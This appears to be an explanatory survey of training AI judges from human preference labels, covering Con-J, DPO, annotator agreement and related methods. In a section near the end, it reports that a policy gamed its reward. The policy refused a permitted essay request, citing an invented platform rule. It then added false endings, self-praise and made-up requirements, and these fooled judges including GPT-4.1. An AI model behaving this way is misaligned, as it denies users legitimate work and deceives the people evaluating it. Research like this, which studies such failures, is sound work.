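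Experts still appear to be better than models at judging which unstated requirements an answer must meet, whether an idea is new, and how much a fault matters. The evidence for this is moderately good for rubrics but weaker for peer review, where it comes from one system and from respondents' impressions. The experts' advantage may not last, since most of the models in these comparisons were much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. The evidence doesn't settle whether people or models are better at judging prose.

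None of these studies compares full judgments by the best people with full judgments by the best models. Such a study would give specialists plenty of time, have them and the strongest current models each write a rationale and a verdict on the same pairs of answers, and then have blind raters check both against a known correct choice. The closest attempt on problems near the limit of human ability used difficult competition programming, where tests could establish which of two solutions worked. An early version of CriticGPT failed to spot the bugs and did not significantly help the contractors choose. It remains unclear whether the best available people would still write better judgments than models on long mathematical proofs, large software projects and practical advice.

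## Is choosing the better answer easier than writing the reasons?

Choosing the better answer can't be harder than writing the reasons, because a written judgment includes a verdict, so anyone who can write a good judgment can also choose. But the case for preference labels also depends on choosing being a lot easier, and on people still choosing well when nobody asks them to write anything.

The Con-J paper argues for labels on the grounds that they are much easier to obtain than good judgments. But its first version, *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024), also says that collecting good preference data takes a lot of time and money. Both claims can be true, since a label can be expensive and still cost less than a judgment, so the question is how much less.

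### Finding, checking and explaining

People who defend labels often appeal to the broader claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. For example, solving a sudoku may take an hour, while checking a completed one takes a minute or two. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) lists this claim among the assumptions behind scalable oversight and traces it to a 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues.

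Complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with its size, has a version of this claim. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most specialists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean some solutions are far easier to check than to find.

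*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) draws this analogy for language models and predicts that on many tasks, spotting a bad answer is easier than producing a good one. The size of the gap depends on the task. For example, a hash function turns a file into a short string of characters. Checking someone's hash of a file means computing it again, so there may be no gap. Finding a file that produces a given hash is extremely hard, but checking one takes a single computation. The prism problem is more like the first case, because multiplying 6 by 16 to check the height is about as much work as dividing 96 by 16.

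The analogy doesn't apply to most of what judges read. A computer can quickly verify a solution to an NP problem, but not an essay or a business plan. Even within the theory, checking has limits. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) summarizes a 2018 result by Irving and colleagues, in which a judge working directly can settle only questions in NP. Listening to two debaters would let the judge settle questions in PSPACE, which includes questions such as who wins certain board games if both sides play perfectly.

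The analogy to P and NP also fits poorly for a more basic reason. It contrasts finding a solution with checking one, but a person who writes a judgment and a person who gives a label both have to check finished answers. The only difference is that the person writing the judgment also has to explain it.

*Self-critiquing models* also argues that people can often recognize a flaw without being able to put it into words, which supports labels more directly. For example, they can tell cats from dogs at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular photo of a cat doesn't show a dog. A label can record a preference that the person can't explain in a written rationale. But nobody can inspect such a preference to see whether it came from skill or from a liking for long answers.

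Asking for reasons may not reveal this either. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators justified their choices, and a language model classified what the justifications mentioned. Only 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned sycophancy, although earlier research had found that both substantially influence people's choices. The researchers attribute the low rates to their instructions, which told annotators to focus on substance. But style may also have influenced the annotators without their noticing or admitting it.

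### How much time does a label save?

Researchers at NVIDIA collected labels and written feedback in the same task. Wang, Zeng and colleagues describe the labels in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) and the written feedback in a companion paper, *HelpSteer3* (2025). Each annotator saw a request and two answers from different models. They rated each answer on five scales and wrote 50 to 250 words about how helpful it was. Then they compared the two answers on a six-step scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better, and gave a short reason. Three to five people did each task. This produced 40,476 comparisons and written feedback on 81,642 answers. The feedback averaged 438 characters, or roughly 70 words.

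The conversation and the two answers came to about 6,000 characters on average, or roughly 1,000 words. At 238 words per minute, an average speed for reading nonfiction, that takes about 4 minutes. If a person composes 20 words a minute (an assumption), average feedback on both answers takes another 7. The saving then depends on how long the person spends checking facts or running code:

| Time spent checking | Choosing only | Choosing and writing | How many times faster choosing is |
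|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 minutes | 11 minutes | 2.8 |
| 10 minutes | 14 minutes | 21 minutes | 1.5 |
| 1 hour | 64 minutes | 71 minutes | 1.1 |

These estimates are rough, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Leaving out the reasons saves the time spent writing them, which is a small part of the total time when checking is slow.

It is hard to find direct measurements of how much easier choosing is than writing reasons. Pay rates don't help much either, because Scale AI, one of the two companies that recruited the annotators, sets pay by project, required skill and local cost of living. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) compared choosing with giving ratings, for videos of computer-generated gestures. Choosing was about six seconds faster per page, and people agreed with each other more (a reliability of 0.77, against 0.62 for ratings). However, nobody in that experiment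 wrote reasons, and people can take in a gesture at a glance.

People can also save time by not reading the answers in full. In *Howzat?* (2024), experts compared hints for beginning programmers, some written by people and some by AI. They chose so quickly that they probably didn't read most of the hints in full, though they may have recognized some from earlier comparisons, since the same hints came up repeatedly. Their agreement was still surprisingly high. A quick look may be enough to judge a hint, or the experts may have used the same shortcut.

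*GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on realistic professional tasks, is at the other extreme. Experts in the relevant occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts also wrote detailed justifications, but they presumably spent much of that hour studying the work.

The HelpSteer3 collection leaves out most comparisons like these. Wang and colleagues skipped requests that needed answers longer than 2,000 words and conversations longer than 4,000 words, because both take annotators more effort. The instructions also told annotators to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice. These exclusions make sense for a company that pays for tens of thousands of labels, but they remove many of the cases where choosing would be hard.

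### How far do annotators agree?

Wang and colleagues report high agreement on the HelpSteer3 comparisons, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and the weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Agreement was lowest on multilingual tasks, at 0.857, and close to 0.9 on general, scientific and programming tasks.

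However, the researchers calculated these figures after cleaning the data. For each pair of answers, they kept the three labels that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. This raises agreement whatever the quality of the labels. If five people each pick one of two answers, at least three picks always match, so the three most similar labels would agree perfectly even if all five people had tossed coins. The six-step scale weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier collection of ratings, reports that agreement tended to be low at first and reached 0.706 for helpfulness after its researchers made a similar selection and removed annotators they didn't trust.

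HelpSteer3 annotators also rated both answers and wrote about each before choosing between them, which may well have made their choices more careful. Their high agreement doesn't show that people would agree as much if they only had to choose the better answer.

### What does a single label tell the model?

A label is cheap partly because it contains very little. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, point out that a comparison gives at most one bit of information, much less than a demonstration. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the person is right only with probability p, the label tells the model less about which answer is really better:

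information = 1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

This is about 0.53 bits for a person who is right 90% of the time and 0.12 bits for one who is right 70% of the time.

Developers therefore need a lot of labels. Con-J used about 120,000 for text creation and 50,000 each for mathematics and code. These labels contain at most 220,000 bits in total, enough to store about 4,500 words of plain text. A second annotator verified each label, so annotators made about 440,000 assessments. According to Lambert, the cost of preference data is one reason so many researchers now use language models as judges.

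A developer can get more information from each comparison by asking how much better one answer is. With six possible replies, as in HelpSteer3, each comparison can provide up to about 2.6 bits. Useful training also doesn't always take hundreds of thousands of labels. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on only the 8,063 multilingual comparisons, and it scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, where the best previously reported result was 70.1%. With so few labels, the model must have relied heavily on what it had already learned.

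Written feedback contains far more information than a label, though much of it concerns wording rather than the quality of the answer. Its main advantage is that it can show where a problem is. HelpSteer3 notes that a low mark for factual accuracy doesn't show where the mistakes are in an answer of several thousand words. The researchers gave their written feedback to a separate group of annotators, who used it to edit answers. From a label alone, these editors would have known only which answer had lost. The resulting dataset has 14,461 edited answers.

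### Which comparisons should a developer ask for?

Bıyık and colleagues use a driving example to show that the most informative question in theory can be useless in practice. A self-driving car has to learn how fast its owner likes to merge into traffic, and all that is known so far is that the speed is between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 would halve the range, but nobody can feel the difference. If the owner prefers whichever speed is closer to their ideal, asking about 21 and 29 also halves the range and is much easier to answer. A developer can't control the difference between two written answers so precisely. As models improve, both answers may also be good, which makes the difference harder to notice.

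Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, describe how reliably people choose by adding a number β to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(β × (r(a) − r(b))).

If a scores one point more than b, a person with β = 3 picks a about 95% of the time, while one with β = 0.2 does so only 55% of the time. In simulated navigation tasks, the system learned more from comparisons than from demonstrations when β was low, and less when β was high. This gives some support to Ye and colleagues, because it suggests that comparisons become relatively more useful when people perform badly. But the simulations used the same β for both kinds of feedback and involved routes across a grid, not written judgments. Comparisons can also be more useful than demonstrations without being good enough.

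### Comparisons that take as long as solving the problem

If two 100-line mathematical proofs are equally good except that one contains a single false step, a person has to look for that step to choose correctly for the right reason, which may mean checking every line. Explaining the choice then takes only a sentence, so asking for just the choice saves the person almost no work.

People who don't find the error can still give a label. Suppose that 40% of annotators find it and the rest guess. Half of the guesses will be right, so the share of correct labels is

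0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

The labels are 70% accurate even though most of the annotators missed the error that should have decided their choice. If the flawed proof is more neatly written, and everyone who misses the error prefers it for that reason, the annotators are right only 40% of the time, even though they are just as able to find errors as before.

There are few figures for long proofs or research reports, but *GDPval* comes fairly close because its tasks involve substantial professional work. Its experts spent about an hour on each comparison and agreed with each other 71% of the time. If each comparison has one right answer and the experts make independent mistakes, their accuracy a satisfies a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71, which gives about 82%. Their accuracy could be lower if they tend to make the same mistakes, because two people who are both wrong also agree. Some of the disagreement may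 reflect different professional tastes. *GDPval* also tested an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only slightly less often than they agreed with each other.

More time doesn't always help. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites an experiment in which people evaluated model-written summaries and missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

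### Can more labels make up for mistakes?

If single labels are unreliable, a developer can collect several for each pair and follow the majority. Suppose that 15 people label the same pair, that each is right with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. At least 8 of them have to be right, which happens with probability

P(majority right) = Σ C(15, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 8 to 15,

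where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 15. With p = 0.7, as for the annotators who guess when they miss the false step, the majority is right about 95% of the time. With p = 0.4, as when a neat layout misleads them, it is right only about 21% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. With 101 people, it would be right about 2% of the time.

Repeating labels therefore removes random mistakes but makes shared ones more likely. A real dataset probably contains some of both. If half of the pairs are prone to random mistakes and half to shared ones, single labels are right 55% of the time and majorities of 15 are right 58% of the time. The developer pays 15 times as much to gain three percentage points. The remaining errors also look like a consensus, and a model trained on these labels would learn that consensus.

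*Open Problems* warns that annotators' mistakes can be correlated. It also notes that developers often pay evaluators per example, which gives evaluators a reason to cut corners. People in a hurry are likely to rely on the same visible features, such as length and layout.

Keeping only the labels that agree most can have the same effect as a majority vote. If two of five annotators find the false step and three prefer the neater proof, the filter keeps the three's labels. The HelpSteer3 researchers found in early feedback that outliers tended to be mistaken, so the filter probably helps on ordinary chat answers. But on a proof with a subtle error, the outlier may be the only person who read it properly. With labels alone, that person is outvoted, whereas a written reason would let the others look at the line and see that it is false.

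### When the assumption holds

Choosing is much easier than writing reasons when seeing which answer is better takes less time than describing the difference. That is probably true of most short chat answers, and of qualities that people can recognize but not explain. But the labels are useful only if the difference is hard to overlook and the annotators who miss it don't all lean toward the worse answer.

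Raters can agree more often when the questions are narrower. In *MKA* (2026), which tests AI agents on professional tasks, human raters judged whether work met specific pass-or-fail criteria. Two raters agreed 99.8% of the time, far more often than the *GDPval* experts who compared whole pieces of work, though the tasks were different. But somebody has to write the criteria, which requires much of the expert work that labels are meant to avoid.

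Developers can test how well their annotators choose. Ghosal and colleagues estimate β by first asking people for feedback on tasks where the researchers already know what counts as good. With text, a developer could mix in pairs where a contractor has planted an error in one answer. If annotators choose the answer without the planted error clearly more than half the time, and the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, collecting more labels per pair should help. If they choose it less than half the time, more labels will make the wrong answer look more certain.

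## How is a model trained to write judgments from preference labels alone?

A preference label contains no text to imitate, so Con-J trains a model on judgments that the model writes itself. A program checks whether each judgment's verdict matches the human label, and training makes the judgments that match more likely and the others less likely. This way, nobody has to write or read a rationale.

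Ye and colleagues started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an openly available chat model that could already compare two answers when told to, though not very well. They trained it on three datasets, one of creative tasks such as poems and headlines, one of middle and high school mathematics, and one of code.

### Sampling and sorting judgments

The model judges each pair eight times. Because it chooses its words partly at random, the eight judgments can differ in their reasons and verdicts. Each can be at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words).

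For the prism problem, the label records that Answer 1 is better. Suppose six of the judgments choose Answer 1, one chooses Answer 2, and one hits the length limit before reaching a verdict. The program counts the six as positive and the other two as negative. When unfinished judgments were not counted as negative, the model's judgments grew longer and longer during training.

A training example consists of one positive and one negative judgment of the same pair of answers. Ye and colleagues describe matching every positive judgment with every negative one, which would give 12 examples for the prism. But they also write that eight judgments yield at most four examples, when the judgments split evenly. That is true only if the program uses each judgment once, and the prism would then give two examples.

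### Telling the model which answer is better

If all eight judgments reach the same verdict, there are no right and wrong judgments to contrast. This happens often when the model is consistent. If it chooses the right answer on 90% of its attempts at a pair, all eight attempts agree about 43% of the time (0.9⁸, plus a negligible chance that all eight are wrong). At 95% they agree about 66% of the time, and at 99% about 92%. The attempts also often agree on pairs that the model reliably gets wrong, which are the pairs where the label would be most useful.

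Ye and colleagues get around this by giving the model a hint that one answer is better and asking it for a rationale. They do this twice for each pair, once with the hint that matches the label and once with the opposite hint. If the hint says that Answer 2 is the better solution to the prism problem, the model has to find a reason to prefer it, perhaps that it is shorter. The training example contains the question, the answers and the two judgments, but not the hints, so the model has to learn to reach the right verdict without them. The paper presents hints as a remedy for pairs on which all the judgments agree, but its printed algorithm adds a hinted example for every pair.

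The idea comes from STaR ("Self-Taught Reasoner"), which Zelikman, Wu, Mu and Goodman published in 2022. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning for questions with known answers. When it gets a question wrong, it receives the correct answer as a hint and writes new reasoning that leads to it. The model is then trained to imitate the reasoning that ended in the correct answer. Con-J uses a human preference in place of the known answer, and it also learns from the judgments that were wrong.

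### The DPO loss

Con-J learns from each example through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred text more likely and a rejected text less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model. Write j⁺ for the positive judgment and j⁻ for the negative one. The loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(η × [log(π(j⁺) / π₀(j⁺)) − log(π(j⁻) / π₀(j⁻))]),

where π(j) is the probability that the model in training assigns to writing judgment j, given the question and both answers, and π₀(j) is the probability that the frozen copy assigns to it. The developer chooses η, which sets how strongly a change in these probabilities affects the loss. This is the same loss that a scalar reward model minimizes, except that the "score" of a judgment is now η times the logarithm of how much likelier it has become.

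When training starts, the model and its copy are identical. Both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.693. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +1 for the good judgment, which makes it about 2.7 times as likely as before, and −4 for the bad one, which makes it about 1/55 as likely. Ye and colleagues don't state their value of η, but with η = 0.1 the calculation is

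0.1 × (1 − (−4)) = 0.5, sigmoid(0.5) = 0.622, −log(0.622) = 0.474.

The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.474. The training signal from this example has also weakened, because its strength is proportional to 1 minus the sigmoid, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.378. Training therefore concentrates on examples where the model doesn't yet favor the good judgment by much.

### A very small amount of imitation

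Only the difference between the two log-ratios affects the loss. Log-ratios of −2 and −7 also give a loss of 0.474, although both judgments are now less likely than at the start. A model can therefore reduce its loss while becoming less likely to write the good judgments, as long as the likelihood of the bad ones falls faster.

To prevent this, Ye and colleagues add a second term that rewards plain imitation of the positive judgments:

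total loss = DPO loss + α × [−log π(j⁺)], with α = 0.000001.

The Con-J paper used the smallest α that kept the good judgments from becoming much more or less likely during training. Con-J's judgments all follow the same template, and the paper found that too much imitation can quickly make the good ones more likely and may damage performance.

Without the imitation term, accuracy hardly changed on creation and code, but on mathematics it fell from 85.0% to 81.3%. The good judgments were less likely than in the original model on all three datasets, and by far the most so on mathematics, which fits the explanation. But the term seems too weak to have made the difference. If η is 0.1, the DPO loss initially pushes up the log-probability of a good judgment 50,000 times as strongly as the imitation term does (0.05 against 0.000001). The two become equal only when the sigmoid for an example reaches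 about 0.99999. Some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs. The paper's significance test seems to compare results on individual test items, so it wouldn't detect this variation.

### How accurate is the trained judge?

Accuracy here is the share of new pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the human label, so guessing would give about 50%.

| Judge | Creation | Mathematics | Code |
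|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Imitation of its own correct judgments | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Con-J without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J, full method | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Scalar reward model (scores one answer at a time) | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4o, not trained for the task | 55.6 | 74.8 | 68.1 |

The full method improved the model by 18.8 points on creative writing, 21.6 on mathematics and 8.4 on code. In creative writing, the model went from judging barely better than chance to well ahead of GPT-4o. The method used no new text from people or from a stronger judge.

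Hints account for a large part of the gain on creation and mathematics, while the difference on code is not statistically significant. But removing the hints also reduces the number of training examples. The final mathematics judge learned from about 64,000 examples, and the dataset has about 50,000 labels. If each label contributed one hinted example, as the algorithm specifies, most of the examples were hinted. The experiment therefore can't show whether the gain came from the hints themselves or just from having more examples.

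The advantage over the scalar reward model is much smaller. Both started from the same model and used the same labels. Only the three-point gain on creation is significant. The abstract of the 2024 preprint describes Con-J's performance as "comparable to the scalar reward model", whereas the conference version, with the same figures, describes it as better. "Comparable" is more accurate for mathematics and code. The stronger reasons to prefer Con-J are that people can read its rationales and that it was less affected when the researchers deliberately biased the training data.

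Other researchers can't check these figures directly because the datasets are private, but Ye and colleagues released a version trained on a public dataset, Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K. They tested it on RewardBench, which has about 3,000 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Average accuracy across the benchmark's four categories rose from 69.7% to 86.5%, slightly above GPT-4o's 86.0%. The largest gain was on difficult chat questions (from 44.8% to 79.6%), while accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at 91.3%. On another public test, PKU-SafeRLHF, accuracy rose only from 67.2% to 68.4%. The public comparison doesn't include a scalar reward model.

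A more serious gap in the argument that labels can replace written judgments is that Ye and colleagues never trained the same model on judgments written by people. The nearest comparison is with Auto-J and Prometheus 2, which learned from GPT-4's judgments and did worse than Con-J on most of the public tests, but those judges started from different models and used different data. The experiments show that labels can make a weak judge much better, but they don't test what happens once the judge is as good as the people supplying the labels.

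### Why did imitation do so little?

The model gained only one or two points from imitating its own correct judgments, though these came with the same labels. Ye and colleagues suggest that imitation mostly teaches the wording that correct judgments share. For example, "Answer 1 contains a calculation error" and "Answer 2 contains a calculation error" differ only in the number, and each is right for some pair of answers. A model can get much better at writing such sentences without getting better at choosing the number.

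DPO compares two judgments of the same pair of answers. When both contain the same stock phrases, the changes in probability for those phrases largely cancel out, so more of the training signal goes to the differences between the judgments, such as which answer supposedly contains the error.

This explanation is plausible, though the paper tests only its consequence. If it is right, developers would probably also gain little from training a model to imitate its own correct judgments. Results from other judges trained on labels partly support this.

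### Other judges that learn from a known winner

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024), *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) also let the model write its own judgments and check only the verdict. They differ in where the label comes from and how training uses it.

| Judge | Source of the label | What training favors | RewardBench, before and after |
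|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J, public version, 7B | Public preference dataset | Correct judgments over incorrect ones (DPO) | 69.7 → 86.5 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, 70B | Pairs built so that one answer is worse | Imitation of correct judgments | 75.4 → 88.3 |
| J1, 70B | Pairs built so that one answer is worse | A reward of 1 for a correct verdict | 85.4 → 93.3 |
| Think-J, 7B | Human preference datasets | A reward for a correct verdict, the right format and, optionally, the strength of the preference | 77.5 → 85.3 |

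The scores don't show which method works best, because the judges started from different models. But every judge improved by at least seven points, so Con-J's gains probably weren't peculiar to its private data.

### Labels that nobody has to supply

The Self-Taught Evaluator needs no preference labels from people. Wang and colleagues began with 20,582 requests that people had sent to chatbots. For each request, a model wrote a normal answer, then made up a similar but different request and wrote a good answer to that. In the prism example, the altered request might ask for the volume of a prism with a known height. A good answer to that question is a bad answer to the original, so the researchers know in advance which answer should be judged better.

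The judge writes 15 judgments of each pair. The researchers randomly choose one with the correct verdict to keep, and drop the pair if there is none. They then fine-tune the original model on these judgments, use the improved judge to write new ones, and repeat this five times. A better judge reaches the correct verdict on more pairs, so the training set can grow each round.

The same model scored 85.6 on RewardBench when trained on the human ratings in HelpSteer2 and 88.3 when trained without human labels. But human labels may still be useful. The judge trained on human ratings did better on reasoning problems (86.7 against 81.0), and a scalar reward model trained on the same ratings scored 88.8 overall. On MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's choices, five rounds of synthetic training raised the score only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

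J1 shows the same limit more clearly. Whitehouse and colleagues built 17,000 pairs in the same way and added 5,000 from mathematics problems, where the losing answer reaches the wrong result. On pairs where one answer was verifiably correct, the 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9%. On 10,200 pairs where the only standard was which answer people had preferred, it rose from 65.9% to 66.3%. The eight-billion-parameter judge gained about four points on human preferences, but it started much lower.

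Constructed pairs seem to teach a judge to notice when an answer is wrong or off topic. They contain little information about which of two acceptable answers people prefer, so a developer probably still needs people to choose in those cases.

### Rewarding the verdict directly

J1 and Think-J use reinforcement learning in place of a fixed set of good and bad judgments. Both use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The judge writes a group of judgments of the same pair, each judgment earns a reward, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The size of the adjustment depends on

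advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a correct verdict gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0, and six of eight judgments are correct. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct judgment has an advantage of about +0.58 and each incorrect one about −1.73. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the pair provides no training signal. Con-J uses hints to solve this problem. A benefit of reinforcement learning is that it always samples judgments from the current version of the judge, whereas Con-J samples all of its judgments from the untrained model.

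Whitehouse and colleagues could compare the two approaches because an earlier judge, EvalPlanner, had learned from the same pairs through DPO. At 70 billion parameters, J1 scored 60.0 on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, while EvalPlanner scored 56.6. On RewardBench, J1 scored 93.3 and EvalPlanner scored 93.8. The choice of algorithm doesn't seem to matter very much.

Another of their experiments shows roughly how much these scores vary by chance. They trained one version of the eight-billion-parameter judge with a reward for correct verdicts, and another with an added penalty for incorrect ones. With the formula above, the two schemes produce identical advantages, since subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Yet the two versions scored 48.3 and 42.0 on a small test set of 205 pairs, and 85.7 and 85.4 on RewardBench. A gap of less than a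 point between two judges, such as Con-J's lead over the scalar model on mathematics and code, is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

A correct verdict can also depend on something irrelevant, such as which answer comes first. The eight-billion-parameter J1 changed its verdict on 36.8% of the verifiable pairs when the researchers swapped the two answers. Rewarding it only for being right in both orders reduced this to 28.7% and barely changed its accuracy. Ye and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers in training and found that reversing the order left Con-J's average accuracy about the same. Its verdicts on individual pairs could still have changed, because those that became wrong could balance those that became right.

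### A second test of Con-J's design

Think-J comes closest to repeating Con-J's comparisons with public data and human labels. Huang and colleagues trained two small models on the preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Training method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 77.5 |
| Imitation of correct judgments | 74.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO with sampled judgments only | 81.2 | 81.7 |
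| DPO with a critic | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 84.1 | 85.3 |
| Scalar reward model | 83.9 | 77.3 |

The critic is a second model that is given a verdict and writes a rationale for it, much as Con-J does when it gets a hint. It argues for the wrong answer if the judge was right and for the right answer if the judge was wrong. Using the critic added about two points over sampling alone. As with Con-J, DPO worked better than imitation, and it improved further with help producing judgments for both sides.

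The gains in the table don't come from labels alone, because every trained judge in it was also trained on 707 examples with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. After imitating only those examples, Llama scored 76.5 and Qwen 80.0, slightly higher than when they also imitated correct judgments on the full dataset. Further imitation therefore added nothing here, which supports Ye and colleagues' account. Reinforcement learning without the 707 examples still brought Llama to 80.8, so most of the gain came from the labels.

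The Self-Taught Evaluator remains an exception, since it improved by almost 13 points through imitation alone. It was ten times as large, its training data had equal numbers of verdicts for the first and second answer, and another model wrote the judgments for its first round. Any of these could explain the difference, and no experiment has tested them separately.

Against scalar reward models, Think-J's results are as mixed as Con-J's. It was clearly ahead with Qwen and level with Llama.

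### What happens when a policy trains against such a judge?

These tests all use existing answers, but a policy in training keeps writing new ones. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what policies learn from a judge's rewards. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in place of human annotators to score answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to predict those scores, then trained policies against the judges for up to 1,200 steps. Finally, they had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' new answers, to see whether the policies had learned to write answers that gpt-oss-120b would score highly or only answers that the judges rewarded.

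The judges closest to Con-J wrote out their reasoning but learned only from the labeler's scores. Their reward was

reward = 1 − (predicted score − labeler's score)² / 81,

so predicting 7 when the labeler had given 5 earned about 0.95. Other judges first imitated the labeler's written reasoning and then trained with the same reward. On existing answers the two methods gave similar results, at least for judges with four billion parameters. Agreement with the labeler, on a scale where 100 is perfect, was 85.1 for labels only and 85.9 with imitation of the reasoning.

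Policies trained against judges that had learned only from scores earned higher and higher rewards from the judge but could not reach high scores from the labeler, a problem known as reward hacking. Judges that gave a score without reasoning also led to reward hacking. Making those judges larger only delayed it, and a penalty for drifting from the original policy did not prevent it. When the judges had imitated the labeler's reasoning, the policies' scores from the labeler rose along with their rewards.

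But the answers that earned those high scores were terrible. Asked for a 350-word essay on which habits to change in order to succeed, one policy refused, claiming that the platform's rules prohibited writing essays. It then added a marker suggesting the answer had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule against this exact request. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of this policy's answers and found the same strategy throughout. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular benchmark called Arena-Hard. On the benchmark's creative writing section, the policy, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, beat the baseline 89.6% of the time, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5.

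A policy also learned to exploit judges that compare two answers, as Con-J does. In this version of the experiment, an answer's reward was the share of other answers to the same request that it beat. The policy again inserted false endings and praise for itself, and it made up extra requirements that its answer happened to meet. Comparison is also slower. Eight answers need eight scores but 28 comparisons, even if the judge sees each pair only once, and training took roughly six times as long.

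These results are a problem for the idea that labels can replace written judgments. Judges that had only labels did almost as well on existing answers as judges that had the labeler's reasoning, but they were much worse as a source of rewards. Unlike Con-J, though, the experiment used labels that came from a model and were scores rather than choices, and it trained the judges by reinforcement learning without hints. Ye and colleagues didn't train a policy against Con-J, so nobody knows whether it would work better as a source of rewards.

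Liu and colleagues also kept each judge fixed while the policy trained. People would easily choose an actual essay over a refusal, so developers could probably correct this failure cheaply by regularly collecting new labels on the policy's latest answers and retraining the judge. New labels wouldn't help if the policy learned to write answers that people also wrongly prefer.

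## Do preference labels draw out what the model already knows, or teach it something new?

Ye and colleagues describe Con-J as "eliciting what the LLM already knows", with human preferences as the supervision. If they are right, annotators don't need to know more than the model. Their labels only have to steer it toward using what it knows, and a few careful ones might be enough. But if the labels teach the model how to judge, its judgments depend on what the annotators know, and a shortage of people who can write good judgments may become a shortage of people who can label well.

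### Telling elicitation from teaching

Elicitation means getting a model to use or state what it already knows. Here, a model "knows" any information it holds or can compute, even if its outputs don't reliably show it. Researchers call such information latent knowledge. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether training mainly makes the model more likely to do things it could already do, or expands what it can do. The training method alone doesn't determine which happens. Imitation can teach new skills if the demonstrations are good enough, and reinforcement learning may only amplify existing behavior if a strong penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

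Accuracy doesn't settle it either. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can score the same before training, and that both can improve with more data. They suggest measuring how much the model has to absorb from the labels on the way:

EDL = sum over all labels of (loss on the label before training on it − final model's average loss on new examples).

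When the loss is measured in bits, excess description length (EDL) is the number of bits of information that the model has learned from the labels and can use on new examples.

Suppose two judges start by guessing, with a log loss of 1 bit per label, and both end up 90% accurate and 90% confident in their verdicts, with a loss of about 0.47 bits per label. The first already has the ability and jumps to its final level after 20 labels, so it absorbs 20 × 0.53, or about 11 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 labels and absorbs about 265 bits, roughly 25 times as much. Donoway and colleagues reason that if the model already has a few approaches and one of them is right, one or a few examples may be enough to pick it out. This part of their paper relies on simplified models of learning, not on experiments with language models.

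Needing few labels is therefore one sign that training draws out what the model already knows. Two other signs would be that the untrained model already wrote the right judgment in some of its samples, or that training improved the model on tasks for which it had no labels.

Evidence that labels draw out what a model already knows can be quite convincing when the labels and the test cover different subjects. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple formula that reads a model's internal activity without changing the model. They trained it only on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious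 one 87% of the time. The labels contained nothing about malicious commands, so that knowledge must have come from the model. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the figure was only 67%.

### How does Con-J do on these tests?

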